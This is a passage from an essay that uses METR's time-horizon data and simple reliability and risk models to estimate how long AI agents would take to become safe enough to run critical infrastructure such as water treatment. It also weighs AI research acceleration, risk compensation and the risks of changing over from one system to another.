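The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve predicts a given success rate. METR expects an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

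When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly.

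The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This makes estimates of the phase's length somewhat more reliable, because the calculations below use the doubling time and not the horizon of any particular model.

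A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for running a waterworks, and METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the 2025 data, so METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but it is a long extrapolation, because going from an 80 per cent success rate to one failure in a thousand means reducing failures by a factor of 200.

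GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success on tasks near that length depended largely on the task. In METR's tests, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every run, it would have succeeded on all six runs for only one task in 64.

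An owner could use this pattern to avoid some of the risk, by handing over only the tasks that the machine always gets right. But six successes are weak evidence that it always gets a task right, since a system that fails 39 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding six times in a row.

### From half right to nearly always right

The philosopher Toby Ord found a simple way to estimate how long high reliability takes to arrive. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes in human time. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same rule, so the 50 per cent horizon, H, works like a half-life. For a task of length t,

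chance of success = 2^(−t / H)

An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the task length at which the success rate is p gives

t = H × ln p / ln 0.5

If H is the length of task that a model completes half the time, the length t that it completes 99.9 per cent of the time is H / 693. GPT-5's H is about two hours, so it would reach 99.9 per cent only on tasks that take a person 12 seconds.

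An agent that can do a task half the time today will do it 99.9 per cent of the time once all its horizons have grown by the same ratio, 693-fold. That takes about 9.4 doublings, or 2.8 years at 3.6 months per doubling and 5.5 years at seven months. Every further tenfold cut in failures takes another 3.3 doublings, or one more year at the faster pace.

Ord later decided that the assumption was probably wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which agents were most likely to fail early in a task and became steadily less likely to fail as they went on. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe how machines fail:

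chance of success = 2^(−(t / H)^k)

The shape k is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and less than 1 if it declines. The fitted values for AI agents clustered around 0.6. An agent with this shape does better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicted, and worse on very short ones. Getting from 50 to 99.9 per cent now takes 9.4 / 0.6 doublings, or about 15.7.

| Success rate | Constant risk, doubling in 3.6 months | Constant risk, doubling in 7 months | k = 0.6, doubling in 3.6 months | k = 0.6, doubling in 7 months |
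|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 99.9% | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 4.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 99.999% | 4.8 years | 9.4 years | 8.0 years | 15.6 years |

These delays are measured from when an agent first completes the task half the time. They depend heavily on k, which is uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes imply a k of about 0.83 and a delay of 3.4 years for 99.9 per cent reliability.

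The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR uses the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves give similar horizons at middling success rates, but the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon is only a twentieth as long. That difference is 4.3 doublings, or 1.3 years at the faster pace. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he calls horizons at 99 per cent reliability "deeply uncertain".

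The declining risk may also be partly an artefact of mixing easy and hard tasks. In a footnote to his first essay, Ord pointed out that such a mixture would produce the decline even if the risk stayed constant within each task. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the attempts still going later are mostly at easy ones. GPT-5's results look like such a mixture. The fitted k for people, about 0.37, is suspect for a similar reason. Taken literally, it means people would need even longer than AI to get from 50 to 99.9 per cent, although pilots and nurses do many short tasks with very few mistakes. METR's human results combine people of different abilities, which could produce a low k in the same way. If mixing explains most of the effect, the constant-risk figures are the better guide for an owner who automates one well-defined job.

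The town's waterworks needed a 900-fold reduction in failures, from nine wrong hours a year to one in a century, which takes 9.8 halvings of the failure rate. At the faster pace, this would take 2.9 years if each doubling of the horizon halved the controller's failures. With a k of 0.6, it would take 4.9 years, because each doubling would remove only about a third of the failures on a short job like dosing.

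### What software tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. But when someone runs a water supply, two sensors may disagree, a contractor may not arrive, and people may fall ill days after a mistake. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when judges assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

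METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across the economy. If every field improved at the faster pace, one whose horizons were a hundred times shorter would be only two years behind. A slower trend would cause a much longer delay. If failure rates in water treatment halved every two years, the 900-fold gap would take almost twenty years to close.

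Machines seem to be weakest at judgement, which people need most in a crisis. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both tasks, as in managing a flood, it is hard to say in advance what a right answer looks like, though the work is otherwise different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

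OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their agents perform in everyday use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with horizons estimated from METR's data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster pace. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of capability and some of the tasks that staff gave to agents may have been impossible.

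Even within software, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A calculation that uses 3.6 months for every doubling could be wrong by years in either direction.

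Operating for a long time is also different from completing a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, dosing a town's water every hour for a century is one very short task done 876,000 times. The town needs a machine that almost never fails at an easy task, rather than one with a century-long time horizon, and METR has the least data on that kind of reliability. Its data also include nothing like a flood. If ordinary errors halve every few months but errors during floods halve every few years, the phase will last until the machine is reliable enough to handle floods safely.

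### A simple model of the danger

The length of the phase is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let year 0 be the time when people first trust machines enough to hand everything over. A society that did so at once would suffer catastrophes at a rate of r per year, and the rate halves every T years as machines improve. If full dependence begins in year a, the expected number of catastrophes from then on is

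N = r × 2^(−a/T) × T / ln 2

The middle factor is the improvement made before anyone depends on the machines. The last factor comes from adding up a risk that keeps halving. Because a society can end only once, the useful figure is the chance of at least one catastrophe. If catastrophes occur at random, that chance is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number of them.

With r = 0.2, or one catastrophe every five years at the start, and a safety threshold of one in 10,000 years, the model gives these results:

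| Risk halves every | Full dependence begins | Length of the phase | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 0 | 11 years | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1 year | Year 5 | 6 years | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 5 years | Year 0 | 55 years | 1.44 | 76% |
| 5 years | Year 5 | 50 years | 0.72 | 51% |

Waiting five years cuts the expected number of catastrophes 32-fold if machines improve quickly, but only by half if they improve slowly. To reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 1 per cent, a society has to wait about five years if improvement is fast and about 36 if it is slow.

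Most of the danger comes early. In the 55-year phase, half of the expected catastrophes occur in the first five years, and only about 3 per cent after year 25. Ending the phase thirty years sooner would therefore make a society hardly any safer, while delaying its start by five years would halve the expected number of catastrophes.

Catastrophes come from rare conditions and common-mode failures, and no data show that these are becoming less likely nearly as fast as METR's horizons grow. If catastrophe rates did fall that fast, T would be 0.3 years, and even a society that handed everything over at once would face a risk of only 8 per cent. Part of the risk might not fall at all. If an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 remained however good the machines became, it would amount to a 9.5 per cent risk every century, and the phase would never end by the standard in the table.

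### Reasons to expect a short phase

AI is now speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company's internal data, estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

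Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The main public figure is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of a capability index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

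On the constant-risk model, halving the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 to 1.8 months would also halve the delay between 50 and 99.9 per cent reliability, from 2.8 years to 1.4. But the 3.6-month figure may already include some of that speed-up, in which case halving it would count that part twice.

Progress could also keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to have doubled overall progress, because much of their progress depends on computing power rather than labour. Better models would raise their productivity further. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent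 runaway acceleration.

If progress compounded, so that each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the 9.4 doublings would take 1.9 years. But an endless series of such doublings would take only three years, so every machine would become perfectly reliable by the end of 2029, which is hard to believe. The process would slow before then, because pumps would still wear out and a flood would still come only once in thirty years.

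Faster progress also doesn't make it easier to confirm by testing that a machine is safe. The phase ends when the failure rate is low enough, whether or not anyone knows it is. A cautious society might then keep its operators for decades longer than it needs to, which wastes money but does no other harm.

Slow adoption in dangerous fields, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe, is a better reason to expect a short phase. If water companies take twenty years to become dependent on AI, and the gap between trust and safety takes five or ten years to close, the phase never begins. This argument doesn't depend on acceleration, but it assumes that better machines don't speed up adoption.

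### Spending the gains

The machines in use are usually older than the best ones available. Industrial control equipment often stays in service for fifteen or twenty years. If the latest controllers become safe in 2.9 years, but towns keep buying unsafe ones until then and replace each after fifteen years, the last unsafe controller will leave service after about 18 years. Remote updates would shorten this delay, but they would also let one faulty update reach every town on the same day.

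People may also respond to each improvement in safety by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment the American government had begun requiring in new cars. Engineers expected it to save many lives. Peltzman concluded that it had not reduced total deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. More people inside cars survived, but more pedestrians died.

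An experiment with taxis in Munich in the 1980s found something similar. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which help a driver steer while braking hard. Over three years, these taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Their drivers took corners more sharply and kept less carefully to their lanes.

Organizations can do the same thing without anyone feeling safer. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, describe a "law of stretched systems". An organization under pressure uses any improvement to work faster or do more, until it is again close to its limits. A water company whose controller halves its errors might run one treatment plant instead of two, since it no longer needs the spare capacity. The supply would then fail about as often as before, and more people would lose their water each time.

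The model can include this. If people use up a fraction c of each improvement, so that the risk falls more slowly by that proportion, the effective halving time becomes

T / (1 − c)

With T = 1 year and immediate dependence, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if people do not compensate and 44 per cent if they use up half of each gain. If they use up four fifths, the halving time is five years and the chance is 76 per cent. If they use up all of each gain, the risk never falls.

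Most of the evidence suggests that people don't take enough extra risk to cancel out safety improvements. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wider belt use reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. About 54,600 people died on American roads in 1972, compared with about 40,000 a year recently, although Americans now drive more than twice as far. Airlines carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in crashes in a typical year. Not every technology has followed this pattern, since steamboat deaths rose for decades.

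Regulators can limit how much of a gain in reliability people use to increase output. Aircraft at high altitude used to have to fly at least 2,000 feet above or below each other because altimeters were imprecise. Between 1997 and 2005, better instruments allowed regulators in much of the world to halve this distance and fit more aircraft into the same airspace. This stretched the system, but regulators first had to show that the risk of collision would stay below a fixed limit.

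These examples may still be too optimistic a guide to rare failures. Drivers and airlines can count their accidents, so they notice when they have relaxed their precautions too much. A town that has not yet flooded gets no such warning, so the council may dismiss the operators because ordinary errors have become rare. If automation improves only in everyday performance, even a modest cut in precautions can leave a society in more danger than before.

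### New machines, new faults

Each major change of technology can also bring back some of the early danger, as it did with the A320 and the 737 MAX. A city that has spent thirty years making its automated waterworks safe might replace the control system with one that also runs the power, the hospitals and the deliveries, because a single system costs less. The city could learn little from the old system's operating record about how the new one fails.

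In the model, if the risk halves every year and each new system starts again at r = 0.2, every changeover adds 0.29 expected catastrophes. A society that goes through five of these short phases is therefore in as much danger as one that goes through a single phase in which the risk halves every five years. Each faces 1.44 expected catastrophes and a 76 per cent chance of at least one.

Engineers can learn from earlier systems, as makers of jet airliners learned from earlier aircraft, so assuming that they start again from nothing is probably too pessimistic. If each new system started with half the risk of the previous one, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.29 + 0.14 + 0.07 and so on, which never exceeds 0.58 however many changeovers there are. The chance of catastrophe would then stay below 44 per cent.

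Overlap helps more than either. If the society kept its old system running for five years beside each new one, and could go back to it at any time, a changeover would add only 0.009 to the risk. Thirty-two such changeovers would add as much risk as one without overlap. But the old system must be able to carry the full load for all five years, and there must be people who still know how to run it.
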